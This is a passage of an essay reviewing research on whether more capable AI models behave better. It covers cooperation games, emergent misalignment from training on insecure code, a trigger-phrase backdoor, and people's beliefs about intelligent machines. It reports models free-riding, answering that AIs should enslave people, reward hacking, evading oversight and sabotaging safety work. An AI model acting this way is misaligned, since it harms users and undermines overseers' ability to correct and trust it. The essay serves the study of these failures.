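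Another 2025 paper, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by David Guzman Piedrahita, Yongjin Yang and colleagues, used a public goods game with many rounds. Models could join a group with or without sanctions, and could spend their own points on rewarding or punishing others. Some of the models that answer directly reached and sustained a high level of cooperation. OpenAI's o1 models often failed to do so, and took advantage of the others' contributions.

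The reasoning models did worse than the Warwick students with higher test scores, who learned that they earned more by cooperating. The models had the same incentive to keep cooperation going in Li and Shirado's repeated games, but they made selfish choices that weren't especially clever, and groups with more of them earned less.

These games are uncertain evidence about a model's goals. Points are worth nothing to a language model, and one trained to solve mathematics problems may treat the game as a puzzle whose correct answer is to keep the points. A model that answers directly may also just be repeating the polite answer that safety training encourages. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1 in 2024 and has since replaced both, so the gap may differ in current models.

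Even so, while reasoning brought models' judgments about other people's dilemmas closer to human ones in the Moral Machine results, it made models less generous when they had something to give. A study that measured only one of these effects would give a misleading idea of how reasoning affects conduct in general.

### Changing conduct without changing ability

The closest thing to a controlled experiment, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), came about partly by accident. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues took GPT-4o, which had already been through OpenAI's safety training, and trained it further on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user made an ordinary request for coding help, and the answer contained code with a security flaw but did not mention the flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics, violence or AI.

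The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers to eight chosen questions were what the researchers call misaligned. Some said that AIs should enslave people, and others gave dangerous advice to someone who was merely bored. The original GPT-4o almost never answered like this. The extra training left most of the model's general ability intact, so a large loss of capability doesn't explain the change in its behavior.

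Betley and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out what had caused the change. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model learning to give people something harmful without telling them.

The researchers also trained a version of the model on data in which the insecure code appeared only after a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never without it. This is strong evidence that a model's capability does not determine how it behaves, because the same model, with the same parameters, gave both kinds of answer.

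Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found a similar effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. When Betley and colleagues published their work in *Nature* in 2026, they reported a rate of about 50 percent in GPT-4.1, a more capable model than GPT-4o. GPT-4.1's greater ability did not protect it, and may have made it quicker to generalize from the narrow training.

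Training a model to cheat can have the same effect as training it on insecure code. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes how models trained on fairly harmless cheating later cheated in ways that required causing serious harm and evading human oversight, although the models' awareness of being tested may have influenced the results. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage work on AI safety. Much of this wider misconduct disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating on those tasks was acceptable. As with the class on computer security, the model learned different lessons from the same behaviour depending on how the instructions presented it.

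These experiments also give some reason for hope, because if a little bad training can affect a model's behaviour widely, good training might too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside the model that resembled a villainous character and grew stronger after the bad training. A few hundred examples of good answers were enough to restore normal behaviour.

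This suggests that models learn something like a character from human writing, and that good traits within it tend to go together. That gives some support to Railton's idea that moral and other abilities might develop together. But the models had also learned to imitate other characters, and a small amount of training could replace the good one with another. Capability may still influence conduct, but in these experiments any influence was too weak to prevent 6,000 examples of bad code from changing it.

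### Why clever machines seem trustworthy

Myers and Everett ran nine studies, with 3,895 participants mostly in Britain, to test whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. They preregistered all nine, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

In several of the studies, participants read about an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, described as having been rated by experts as very high or very low in intelligence. Participants expected both the AI and the man to be more moral when highly intelligent. In another study, a pill raised Tom's intelligence from very low to superhuman, and a breakthrough in machine learning did the same for OmegaAI. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the AI's morality rose by about 1.1 points and ratings of Tom's by about 0.2.

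Participants might have meant only that a clever machine would know more about morality, which would be a reasonable guess, so Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid hurting them. They also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals were. The boost in intelligence raised expected competence by about 2.4 points for both Tom and the AI, and expected motivation by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.8 for the AI.

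The boost also made people trust the AI much more, but did not do the same for Tom. The evidence would justify the reverse, since intelligence and good conduct are at least somewhat linked among humans. Part of the difference may be because participants trusted the AI less to begin with, so their trust had more room to rise. When Myers and Everett asked directly how much the boost would change moral motivation, participants gave about the same answers for Tom and the AI.

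Across the studies, higher intelligence sometimes made the AI seem more dangerous to participants, sometimes less, and sometimes made no clear difference. In the last study, participants expected the boost in intelligence to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. They seem to have recognised that a capable machine could do more harm, while also expecting it to be less inclined to do so.

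Myers and Everett accept, citing Takemoto, that more capable models currently tend to agree more with human moral judgments. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety engineering, including training on human ratings and paying people to look for bad behaviour before release. Their own studies measured people's beliefs, so they do not test that explanation, but the emergent-misalignment experiments support it. Myers and Everett also warn that if voters and politicians believe AI becomes good simply by becoming more intelligent, they may see less need to fund the work that has made current models behave as well as they do.
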